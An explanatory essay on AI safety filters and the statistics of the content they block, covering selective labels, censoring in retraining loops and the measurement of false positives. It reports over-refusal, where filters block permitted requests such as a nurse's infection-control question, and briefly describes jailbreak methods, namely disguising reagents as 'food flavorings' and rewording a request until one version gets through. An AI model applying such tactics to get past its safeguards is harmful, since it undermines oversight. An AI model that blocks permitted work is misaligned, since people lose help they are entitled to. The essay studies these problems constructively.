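# Safety classifiers and the unseen outcomes of the content they block

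## What a safety filter sees and what it never finds out

A safety filter is a classifier that scores the text going into or coming out of an AI model and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. AI companies use these filters to keep their chatbots from giving users material such as instructions for making a nerve agent or encouragement to self-harm. The action may be a refusal, an answer cut off partway, or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. All of these count as blocks, since the user does not get the response they asked for. Filtering is widespread in chat applications, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of researchers and engineers on open AI models.

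Safety filters stop people with ordinary purposes and let through material they should have stopped. Both errors are hard to measure, because a block prevents the event that would have shown whether it was right.

### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long anthrax spores survive on hospital bedding. The question could come from an infection-control nurse writing a cleaning protocol or from someone planning to harm people.

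An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. On its cloud service, Microsoft runs both the prompt and the model's response through a group of classifiers that each detect particular kinds of harmful content. If the prompt scores too high, the service returns an error code instead of an answer. The model never responds to a blocked prompt, so there is no response for anyone to inspect later.

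If the prompt passes, the model starts to write and an output filter checks the response as it streams out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), with one classifier for the prompt and a second that read only the response. Attackers exploited this separation by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks harmless without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore switched to an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which scores the response together with the prompt.

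Cunningham and colleagues' production system works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. A running average smooths this score so that one odd word does not push it over the threshold. When the score crosses a first threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The system then adds 0.55 of the probe's score to 0.45 of the classifier's, and the total determines whether it refuses. The researchers ran the system in shadow on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. For every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the full system marked 500 (0.05%) for refusal.

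In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that their system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage version, they chose a threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks that hired testers had written. Both methods are sensible, but neither requires knowing what users did with the answers they received.

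When an output filter stops a response partway through, part of a draft already exists. Anthropic's API then ends the stream with the stop reason "refusal" and attaches a category and an explanation, according to *Handle streaming refusals*. Microsoft uses the label "content_filter" for the same purpose. What the user gets next depends on the product. Claude Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model on some flagged questions. According to Anthropic's help pages, users who have turned off automatic switching can edit the message and try again, or send it to a weaker model themselves.

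The last step is logging. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its developer interface for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, though some customers have permission to exclude their content. Anthropic keeps a flagged chat for up to two years and the chat's safety scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain for five years after the chat is deleted.

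When a filter blocks the question about anthrax, the company has the prompt and usually keeps it for some weeks. It has a draft answer only if an output filter did the blocking, and possibly only the first few sentences. It has no information about what the user would have done with the answer. The log may include a retry, but that doesn't help identify the user's intent, because an annoyed nurse and an attacker would both rephrase the question.

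### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. The term comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), who studied bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court observes whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge has released that defendant. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, introduces the subject with lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. According to D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core difficulty is that the data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

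Let X be everything on record about a request, including the prompt, any draft and the filter's scores. Let D be the decision, with D = 1 for release and D = 0 for a block. Let Y be the outcome that would follow release, with Y = 1 for harm and Y = 0 for no harm. Every request has a Y, but Y can enter the data only when D = 1. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, record Y as missing whenever D = 0. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) instead multiplies Y by D. This keeps the algebra simple, but it gives every blocked request a zero, the same value as a harmless release, so an analyst who ignores D will count every block as a mistake.

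Missing outcomes can make a model look more accurate than it is. In an invented example, a bank lends to the better half of its applicants, and 5% of these borrowers default. The bank then tests a model that predicts everyone will repay. The model is right 95% of the time on the bank's records, but if 30% of the rejected half would have defaulted, it is right for only 82.5% of all applicants. Another ten years of records on approved borrowers would still give 95%. Chen and colleagues state formally that, as the sample grows, the error rate on labelled cases settles at the error rate among released cases, which generally differs from the rate in the whole population.

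Correcting for the difference normally requires two conditions. First, the data must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, so that among cases alike in those respects, knowing the decision doesn't help predict Y. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of release, a condition called overlap. The first condition is doubtful for judges' decisions, because a judge may act on things in the courtroom that no dataset contains. Overlap is more plausible, since a more lenient judge might have released a defendant whom another judge detained.

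By contrast, a safety filter acts on a score computed from material the company holds. No hidden impression affects the decision, so any company that keeps its records can meet the first condition. But a filter with a fixed threshold gives every request that scores above it zero chance of release, so overlap fails for the very requests whose outcomes are in question.

Wei assigns a lender a gain of 1 − c for a repaid loan, a loss of c for a default and, for convenience, zero for a rejection, where c sets the relative cost of failure. The true cost of a rejection is "unknowable" because nobody observes what the applicant would have done, though Wei supposes that rejection usually leaves the applicant worse off. An AI company that scored refusals the same way would record no loss from refusing the nurse's question.

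### Policy labels and outcome labels

A lender who has turned an applicant away has only the application form. The operator of a filter has more to go on, because the blocked text is itself a large part of what the filter was judging. A reviewer can read the prompt and give it a policy label, which records whether it breaks the company's rules. An outcome label records whether delivering the content led, or would have led, to harm in the world. François and colleagues draw a related distinction between harms and the hazards that may cause them, and a policy label marks a hazard.

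Filters learn from policy labels. In the training data that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a label of 1 means that an exchange contains harmful content requiring refusal. The rules behind such labels concern kinds of text and kinds of help. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the same system, gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, a treaty category that includes nerve agents. A rule like this applies whether or not a given student ever enters a laboratory.

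A response that breaks the rules may lead to no harm because the reader was merely curious or lacked the skill and equipment to act on it, while a response that keeps to the rules may help someone do damage, as a dry paragraph on spores and cotton might. Assigning a policy label also takes more work than just reading the text. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, built a benchmark of 1,250 conversations and had two annotators independently label 571 of them. Two more reviewers then had to help settle the disagreements, and one of the original annotators labelled the rest under the refined guidance.

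When a filter blocks a prompt, even the policy label is incomplete, because a harmful prompt doesn't always produce a harmful response. Hu and colleagues compared filtering the prompt, the response and both. Filtering only the response gave users the largest share of safe and relevant answers, which is consistent with the model safely handling many prompts that an input filter would have blocked. But it also let through more harmful responses than filtering both. They could make this comparison because they sent the prompts to the models with the outside filter switched off, so every prompt had a response to label. When a live input filter blocks a prompt, there is no response to label. Hu and colleagues' measure of wrongful blocks avoids this gap by counting any block on a safe prompt as an error, "regardless of the unobserved response". This is a reasonable measure of customers' experience,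 but it doesn't show what the model would have written.

| What happened to the request | Policy label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocked it | Available for the prompt; no response to judge | Never available |
| Output filter blocked it | Available for the prompt and for as much of the draft as exists | Never available |
| It passed | Available for prompt and response, if someone reviews them | Seldom available |

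### Why a passed response reveals less than a passed loan

The comparison with lending fails in the last cell of the table. A borrower owes fixed sums on fixed dates to the bank that approved the loan, so the bank learns whether every borrower it accepted repaid or defaulted.

Once the user closes the window, the company cannot see what happens as a result of an AI response. Any harm may come months later and fall on somebody who has never used the product and may not know that a chatbot was involved. If no harm follows, nobody reports it. A lender can count a repaid loan as a good one, but an AI company cannot count a response as harmless because it heard nothing, since it would not hear about most harm either.

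The text of a single exchange is often poor evidence even of intent. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect in June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days because, it says, some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might, for example, reword the same request hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only when classifiers examine many requests together. Any one of those exchanges might be labeled as within policy. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise, so if an injury comes to light in the third month, the related conversation may already be gone.

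In lending, D = 1 is enough for the bank to learn Y. With a safety filter, D = 1 is necessary but not enough, because the harm must also surface and someone must trace it back to the exchange. The company will learn Y in a small fraction of the cases where Y = 1 and almost never where Y = 0, so the outcomes it sees are few and skewed toward harm. Outcomes are therefore missing on both sides of the threshold. Statistical methods from credit scoring require good records of how accepted applicants turned out. An AI company that borrows these methods must either apply them to policy labels, which don't measure Y, or rely on the few serious harms it knows about.

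### Counting the errors

The usual error rates can all be calculated from one small table, like the one below, which sorts a million exchanges by policy label. The figures are invented, except for the flag rate, which is set to match the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked | 300 | 200 | 500 |
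| Passed | 100 | 999,400 | 999,500 |
| Total | 400 | 999,600 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly, here 500 in a million, or 0.05%. Over-refusal by policy label means blocking content that the rules allow, which happens 200 times in the table. Missed harm by policy label means letting through exchanges that break the rules, which happens 100 times. Precision is the share of flagged content that is harmful, here 300 out of 500, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful content that the filter flags, here 300 out of 400, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of allowed content that the filter blocks, here 200 out of 999,600, or about 0.02%.

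People confuse the flag rate with the false-positive rate, and so do companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that 0.05% of all production queries were refused, which is a flag rate. Anthropic's announcement of the same system gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be a false-positive rate. Because harmful requests are rare, 0.05% is still an approximate upper bound on the false-positive rate. But readers are mistaken if they take it as evidence that the filter is seldom wrong when it blocks. If the filter blocks 500 of a million queries, the flag rate is 0.05% whether all of those blocks are correct or none are.

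For the same reason, a falling flag rate is ambiguous. Anthropic's first published system refused 0.38% of traffic, and the drop to 0.05% could reflect fewer wrongful blocks, more missed harm or some of each. Cunningham and colleagues have separate evidence against more missed harm, since paid attackers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. But that result concerns determined attackers and doesn't measure how many requests from ordinary users were wrongly blocked.

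The choice of denominator can also mislead. Hu and colleagues measure the harmful responses shown as a share of all incoming requests rather than of all responses shown, because a filter can lower the latter share simply by blocking more traffic.

Changing the label affects the filter's measured performance far more than changing the denominator. Suppose that 5 of the 300 rule-breaking exchanges in the top row would have led to real harm, and that none of the 200 allowed ones would have. Judged by outcome, the filter over-refused 495 times out of 500, and its precision falls from 60% to 1%, even though it blocked the same exchanges. The company might still be right to enforce the rule if the 5 harms were grave enough. It can find the 200 allowed exchanges by paying people to read the 500 that were blocked, and it can look for the 100 rule-breaking exchanges the filter missed by searching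 the 999,500 that passed. But it can't find the 5 by reading exchanges, because its records don't show what would have happened without the block.

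## How past blocking shapes the next filter

When a company retrains its safety filter, some of the examples come from sources that the current filter has already influenced. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes the general process as a loop. A system fits a model to labelled cases, uses it to accept or reject new ones, adds the accepted cases to its data once their labels arrive, and fits the model again. If the model rejects some kind of case in every round, the system never gets labels for that kind, and the paper calls such cases censored. Censoring may do no damage. For example, some of the applicants a bank always turns away would have defaulted. But the bank's records look the same whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted or repaid.

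A bank has few other sources of labels. An AI company has several, and past blocks affect some of them much more than others.

### Sources of training data

Anthropic trains its filters largely on synthetic examples written from a list of rules called a constitution. The chemical-weapons rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. A language model without safety training writes prompts for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, disguises some with known jailbreaks (phrasings that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and has a model invent new attacks. To keep the classifiers from flagging too much, the team also adds a pool of harmless requests, all supplied by contractors and none taken from production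 traffic.

Censoring is weak when the new filter's training data contains no user requests, because it then makes no difference which requests the previous filter blocked. Even if the old filter blocked every question about anthrax spores on hospital bedding, a model could write a thousand such questions for the new filter's training data and label them harmless.

Past blocks can influence which training examples people think to write. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this kind of error, the team wrote insults such as "X is selfish" and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it safe. Adding 69,000 of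 these examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content, on a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.417 to 0.551. The team needed no data on what happened after a block, and Anthropic likewise began from rewritten rules when it retrained Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. But developers have no reason to write examples that would correct a wrongful block until someone notices it.

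Synthetic examples may also differ from what people actually ask. Cunningham and colleagues say that data more representative of production traffic could improve their classifiers. Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer.

OpenAI's 2022 system therefore relied heavily on real traffic. The team drew a large random sample of production text, masked personal information and ran the latest classifier over it. People then labeled some texts picked at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so random selection alone would have given reviewers very few examples. Selecting texts by score as well turned up as much as 22 times more undesired text in rare categories.

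OpenAI's labels therefore have a very different gap from a bank's. A bank knows least about the applicants it rejected, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read a disproportionate number of the texts its classifier had flagged, and could correct mistaken flags by labelling those texts according to the policy. They rarely saw harmful text with a low score, because it could reach them only through random selection. One of the quality checks had the same weakness. To find harmful texts that the labellers had missed, auditors looked at ten texts per category that the classifier scored above 50%, so the check could not catch any that the classifier had scored lower.

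In another check, the team split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged texts whose scores disagreed with their existing labels, audited some of them, and relabelled all the flagged texts if more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong. This catches scattered mistakes. But if every infection-control question in the data carried the wrong label, both classifiers would learn the mistake and their scores would match the wrong labels.

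A company can also skip the reviewers and use an older filter's output as the label. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their linear probe, replacing the labels from the synthetic pipeline with scores from an earlier classifier they had built from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe could learn any systematic error in that classifier, but they found that the two kinds of label worked about equally well. The exchanges were still synthetic, so blocks on real users didn't affect which examples the probe learned from. Reusing flags from live traffic is riskier, because the old filter then determines both which cases are in the data and how they are labeled.

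Flags can also direct a company's attention without becoming labels. In its 2025 summary of the first system, Anthropic says it could look for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), recorded in July 2026 by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes a clause in Anthropic's safety policy that commits the company to updating its classifiers regularly. The clause lists data from monitoring after the fact, incident response, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and tests by hired attackers. These are mainly ways of finding harm that got through, so they produce reasons to make a filter stricter and very few reasons to relax it.

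Reasons to relax a filter come mostly from users. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that feedback will play a key role in improving its safety systems. In a June 2026 statement to developers, Anthropic (2026) told people who thought a request had been wrongly flagged to run a feedback command in its coding tool, click thumbs-down on the fallback in its apps, or file an appeal form for requests made through its developer interface.

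Complaints are valuable because they concern content the filter blocked, but they come only from users who take the trouble to complain. The nurse with the bedding question may just use a search engine, while somebody testing the filter's limits has a strong reason to insist that the request was innocent. Users must also know that they were blocked. The same statement included an apology for safeguards in Fable 5 that users couldn't see, which gave them little chance to report mistakes. It also included a warning that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

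### Three rounds of retraining

A hypothetical company illustrates the loop. Its reviewers read every prompt that the filter passes and none that it blocks, which is the weakest arrangement. The filter estimates the chance that a prompt breaks the rules and blocks the prompt if the estimate is 10% or more.

Two clusters of prompts each contain 1,000 requests per round. One is questions about cleaning hospital bedding, and the other is home brewers' questions about growing large yeast cultures. In each cluster, 2% of the prompts break the rules, but the first filter scores the hospital questions at 12% and the brewing questions at 9%. At each retraining, a cluster's score moves halfway toward the share of violations among its new labels. If a cluster has no new labels, its score doesn't change.

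| | Hospital questions, blocks left unlabelled | Brewing questions, passed and labelled | Hospital questions, blocks stored as violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in round 1 | 12% | 9% | 12% |
| Score in round 2 | 12% | 5.5% | 56% |
| Score in round 3 | 12% | 3.8% | 78% |
| Score after the third retraining | 12% | 2.9% | 89% |

The filter began with similar errors on the two clusters, but because their scores differed by three percentage points, the company discovered only the error on brewing questions. After three rounds, the brewing score is close to the truth. The hospital score hasn't changed, and the filter has blocked 2,940 permitted questions to stop 60 that broke the rules. All the labelled data comes from brewers, so anyone who checks the filter against it will see accuracy steadily improve.

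*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in lending. A model that rejects good applicants "never corrects its false negatives", and its losses compared with the best possible lender grow without limit.

The last column of the table shows a worse arrangement, in which the company records every blocked prompt as a confirmed violation. Retraining then treats all the hospital questions as harmful and raises their score to 89%. The filter's recorded precision is 100% because every block is counted as correct, but its true precision for these questions is 2%. Chien and colleagues say censoring becomes a problem at this point, when a system treats unseen labels as negative without checking them.

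The mistake can also spread. Suppose the clusters share enough vocabulary that a tenth of the evidence behind the brewing score comes from the hospital labels. The new evidence for brewing questions is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, and their score rises from 9% to 10.4%. The filter now blocks the brewing questions as well and stores them as violations in the next round.

Shared vocabulary can help when the company leaves blocked prompts unlabelled. If training on the brewers' questions also lowered the hospital score by a little more than two points, the hospital questions would start to pass, and their labels would correct the rest of the error. The company could also correct it by reading and labelling a few hundred blocked prompts, so the problem is avoidable for policy labels. Outcome labels are rarely available even for responses that pass, so a filter trained on them might not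 correct the brewing score either.

Chien and colleagues used simulations to test whether ordinary performance checks would reveal the trap. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random good case above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one simulation, the starting data contained no successful examples from a group making up 15% of the population, and the model rejected that group in every round. Its AUC on the data it had collected was 0.811, slightly higher than the 0.795 of a model that started from representative data. On an unbiased sample of the whole population, the first model scored 0.660 and the second 0.756.

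In another simulation, a single change to the acceptance criteria in the first round shut a group out of all later rounds. The AUC was 0.790 on the collected data, while the true value was 0.638. Similarly, if a company launches with a deliberately broad filter and plans to relax it as it learns, but learns only from what the filter passes, the early restrictions can become permanent.

### Missing labels and hidden reasons

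Statisticians classify missing labels by what makes them missing. In the notation used earlier, with X for the record, D = 1 for release and Y for the outcome, labels are missing at random if

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X).

This restates the earlier condition that the record must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If the equation does not hold, the labels are missing not at random.

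Outcomes can be missing at random when the filter's decisions involve no chance. The equation holds for a filter that decides from X alone using a fixed threshold, even if the blocked requests are far more dangerous than the ones that pass.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that used a scorecard built from 13 characteristics to accept 4,000 of 9,780 credit applications. Of the accepted applicants, 169 defaulted. The paper treats the missing repayment labels as missing not at random because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default, but that reason isn't enough by itself. If the bank decided by the scorecard alone and an analyst has all 13 characteristics, the labels are missing at random, however risky the declined applicants were. They would be missing not at random if loan officers sometimes overrode the scorecard on a hunch, or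 if the analyst had only some of the characteristics.

A fixed threshold still rules out overlap, because P(D = 1 | X) is zero for every request that scores above it. The standard correction for missing labels gives each released case more weight the less likely it was to be released, so that it represents similar cases that were blocked. It estimates the overall harm rate as the average of D × Y / P(D = 1 | X). For a request that the filter always blocks, the formula divides by zero, and no released case can represent it. The company's data would be the same whether 2% or 90% of blocked requests would have led to harm. Collecting more traffic or recording each prompt in more detail wouldn't solve this problem.

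Blocking can again depend on reasons hidden from the analyst when something besides the classifier's score affects the decision. For example, Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. Suppose 1,000 people send the same borderline prompt, 900 from accounts in good standing and 100 from accounts under the stricter filter, and an answer would lead to harm in 1% of the first group and 20% of the second. The model answers the 900, and the stricter filter blocks the 100. An analyst who has the text but not the account's status sees harm in 1% of the answered cases and assumes the same rate for the blocked ones, when the true rate is 20 times higher.

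This problem largely doesn't affect policy labels if the rules concern only the text, because identical prompts then get identical labels. For outcome labels, the company can fix it by recording the account's status when it makes the decision and including that status in X. Outcomes are then missing at random again, but the company has no answered cases from restricted accounts, so overlap fails again for those accounts.

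Human review is harder to record. Users with banned accounts can ask Anthropic's staff to investigate further, according to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A reviewer who restores an account may have found the user's explanation convincing or noticed something in older chats. If the company keeps only the decision, anyone who later compares restored accounts with banned ones cannot see what the reviewer saw, just as a researcher studying bail decisions cannot see what the judge saw in the courtroom. Anthropic bases its warnings to developers on violations across the whole account, which may carry prompts from many people, so an account's history can be poor evidence about the person behind any one request.

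### What happened to spam filters, fraud models and loans

Email providers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. Users report spam that reaches the inbox, but many never open the spam folder, so the filter gets feedback on spam it missed but not on legitimate mail it blocked. Sculley (2007), in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, found that this can "cripple" simple learning methods such as the Perceptron, which adjusts its weights only when a label shows that it made a mistake. With feedback only on delivered mail, the only mistakes that get labeled are spam that got through, so every adjustment makes the filter more likely to block similar mail.

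An existing method called apple tasting adapts an ordinary learner to one-sided feedback. It is named after the problem of learning which apples are good when the only way to find out is to bite them. Sculley found that this method could request more labels than it needed, and that two alternatives often did better, even when the class of interest was rare. One chose more carefully which labels to request. The other, to Sculley's surprise, was an unmodified learner that also adjusts when it classifies a case correctly by only a narrow margin. It can therefore learn from legitimate mail that it almost blocked, which gives it some evidence for blocking less. A safety filter trained mainly on attacks that got through would have the Perceptron's problem, so the harmless requests in Anthropic's training data matter.

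The payments company Stripe had a similar experience with card fraud. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a conference talk by Manapat, describes how Stripe trained a model on payments from January to September and validated it on those from October, after allowing two more months for cardholders to notice and dispute fraudulent charges. Validation went well, and Stripe began blocking payments that scored above 50. A year later, it repeated the exercise with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The validation results were much worse, and the new model also did badly in production.

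Manapat accepts that criminals adapt but says this wasn't the reason for such a dramatic fall. In the first year, Stripe trained on data from a period when every kind of fraud went through and led to disputes. In the second year, its own model had already blocked most of the fraud it could recognize, so the new model had few examples of obvious fraud to learn from. The October payments used to test it also contained mainly fraud the old model had missed. Even an equally good model would probably have scored worse on that test, so the drop in validation exaggerates how much worse the model had become, though the bad production results suggest that part of the decline was real. Manapat gives no figures and doesn't explain how Stripe ruled out adaptation, so the talk is better evidence that the problem occurs than of its size. Stripe responded by letting a small random share of the suspect payments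 through.

Stripe's validation results fell, whereas in simulations by Chien and colleagues the AUC on collected data stayed high while the true AUC dropped. The results differed because the models had been rejecting different kinds of cases. Stripe's model mostly blocked real fraud, which left the test data without the easy cases. The simulated models rejected a group containing many good cases, so those mistakes were missing from the data used to test them. A company that validates a safety filter only on traffic the previous filter passed could see either pattern, and couldn't tell from the validation score alone whether the new filter was better or worse.

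Stripe's history also shows a risk of missing harm. An AI company that trained only on traffic its filter had passed would gradually lose its clearest examples of forbidden requests, and a new filter might let through requests the old one had reliably stopped. Synthetic examples protect against this because the company can keep writing obvious violations no matter how few get past the current filter.

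People also change their behavior in response to a filter. Attackers rephrase their requests, and a biologist whose questions keep getting blocked may stop asking. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines it with selective labels. In the paper's setup, a lender deploys a model with parameters θ, and the population responds by shifting to a new distribution of features and outcomes, D(θ). The lender sees everyone's features, accepts applicants whose scores reach a threshold, and observes repayment only for those it accepts. It then retrains on the latest data, and the population changes again.

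An earlier theorem shows that, when the lender can see every label, this process settles down if the population doesn't react too strongly to the model. Specifically, if εβ/γ is less than 1, the process ends at a stable model, meaning one that is the best fit to the population it produces. Here ε is how far the population moves when the model changes, β is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves.

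Valdrighi and colleagues show that this guarantee fails if the lender retrains only on accepted applicants, even when the population doesn't react. In their proof, every applicant would repay. One tenth have the feature x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and some maximum B, and it accepts an applicant if θx is at least zero. Retraining on every applicant's outcome gives θ = 0, which accepts everybody. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the tenth with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their records gives θ = B, and the lender becomes as confident as the model allows that the other nine tenths are bad risks.

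The error in this example is as large as the range of possible parameters permits. This result depends on a very crude model, which can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. A large classifier is less constrained, so the proof shows that retraining on accepted cases can produce the largest possible error, but not how often it does.

Their remedy gives each rejected applicant a range for the probability of repayment and trains the model against the least favourable value in that range. If the theorem's conditions hold, the model stays within a fixed distance of the stable one, though it may never settle. That distance shrinks as the ranges narrow or the lender rejects fewer people. To narrow the ranges, the method uses accepted applicants with similar features, assuming that the probability of repayment differs by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants.

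The researchers tested this on a simulated population based on American credit scores, with 400 rounds of retraining and 100,000 observations in each. Their method came closest to the stable model and nearly matched the losses of a lender that could see every label. Training only on accepted applicants did much worse, and pooling those from the last three rounds hardly helped. A method that divides by the probability of acceptance diverged, as expected where overlap fails. Filling in the missing labels with the model's own repeatedly updated guesses ended further from the stable model, but it matched the losses of the lender with full information in runs where the population reacted more strongly.

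The method depends on L, and a lender with a fixed threshold cannot estimate L from accepted applicants, because their records don't show how quickly repayment changes among the people it rejects. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the correct value, 0.15. In a further test, they estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random and got 0.287. The resulting model was further from the stable one, but its losses rose by only 0.001. A small difference in credit score usually means a small difference in risk, so an expert could suggest a reasonable L. This is less true of prompts. Anthropic illustrates its rules with the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not, although the two requests differ by one word.

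## Judging blocked content without releasing it

The company in the retraining example could have corrected its filter by reading some of the hospital questions it had blocked. Companies can learn a good deal about blocked content without delivering it. They can have reviewers read it, run a new filter beside the old one without acting on the new filter's decisions, generate the missing answers in a closed system, or test the filter on prompts they know are harmless.

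### Reading a random sample of blocks

Suppose a filter blocks 50,000 exchanges in a month, and the company wants to know how many of them its rules allowed. It draws 500 at random from the log and gives each one to two reviewers, along with the written rules but without the filter's scores. A third reviewer settles disagreements. If the reviewers find that the rules allowed 200 of the 500, the company estimates that 40% of its blocks were over-refusals by policy label. The 95% margin of error is about four percentage points, so the filter wrongly blocked roughly 18,000 to 22,000 exchanges.

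The sample has to be random, because users who appeal are not typical of everyone the filter blocks. The company should also count accounts as well as exchanges. Suppose the filter correctly blocks 300 versions of a forbidden request from one person and wrongly blocks one exchange from each of 200 other people. Its precision is 60% by exchange, but only 1 of the 201 people it blocked had made a forbidden request.

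A strong language model can read all 50,000 exchanges, and the company can then use the human sample to correct for the model's errors. Suppose the model labels 34% of all the blocks as allowed. On the 500 that people also read, the model labels 35% as allowed and people label 40% as allowed. The company adds the five-point difference to the model's overall figure and gets 39%.

Reviewers also need to know which rule to apply. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries and expected many false positives. Reviewers applying a rule against answering biology questions would have found almost no over-refusal among those blocks. Anthropic called them false positives because it had a narrower rule in mind, against biology that could help someone cause a catastrophe. By September 2026, Anthropic's help pages listed biology among the three categories with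 its lowest false-positive rates. The company charges for requests blocked in those categories before any output, but not for requests blocked that early in other categories.

Once reviewers find a group of wrongful blocks, the fix can be simple. In preliminary experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers took topics that an earlier version had refused too often, added them to the list of harmless topics, and retrained, which reduced false positives. But reviewers can't measure the filter's recall from blocked content alone, because recall also depends on the harmful exchanges the filter let through.

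### Running a new filter in shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new filter scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, while the existing filter makes the actual decisions. An invented month with a million exchanges might look like this:

| | New filter would block | New filter would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocked | 350 | 150 |
| Old filter passed | 100 | 999,400 |

To find out which filter follows the rules better, reviewers only have to read the 250 exchanges on which the filters disagree. Both filters make any mistakes found in the other exchanges.

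Users received complete answers in the 100 exchanges, so reviewers can judge each prompt and response together. In the 150, the old filter prevented the answer or cut it short. Shadow mode is therefore better at testing a stricter filter than a looser one, because a company that hopes to relax its filter lacks the full responses it most needs to review.

Users also don't react to a filter in shadow mode, because it takes no action. If each of the 450 exchanges that the new filter would block came from a different person, and each person tried twice more after a refusal, a live filter could record 1,350 blocks from the same 450 people. The flag rate in shadow mode would then be a third of the rate after launch.

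### How Anthropic measured 0.38% and 0.05%

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its first classifiers raised refusals by 0.38%, and in 2026 that their successors refused 0.05% of queries. It announced the change as an 87% drop, but the first figure is an increase in refusals and the second is a refusal rate.

The 2025 figure comes from 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations with free and paying users. The researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers, and it refused 19 more conversations with them, a rise of 0.38 percentage points. The figure therefore excludes refusals that the model would have made anyway. Anthropic reported in its 2025 summary that the rise was not statistically significant. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2% to 0.6% if the classifiers alone caused all 19 refusals.

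Those classifiers enforced rules about chemical weapons only. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a system built the same way, but with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic tuned to withstand paid attackers, refused about 44% of such traffic.

The 2026 figure comes from the month of shadow testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts every query that the filter would have refused, whether or not the model would have refused it too. Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The 2026 figure, 0.05%, is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found serious weaknesses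 in them more often. Most of the 87% drop therefore seems to come from differences in rules, thresholds, traffic and counting, and a smaller part from the final design.

Both figures count refusals without checking which of them were mistakes. Let h be the share of traffic that is harmful, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate. Then:

flag rate = h × r + (1 − h) × f

precision = h × r / flag rate

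When harmful traffic is very rare, the first term of the flag rate is nearly zero, so the flag rate is close to f. Precision can still be very low.

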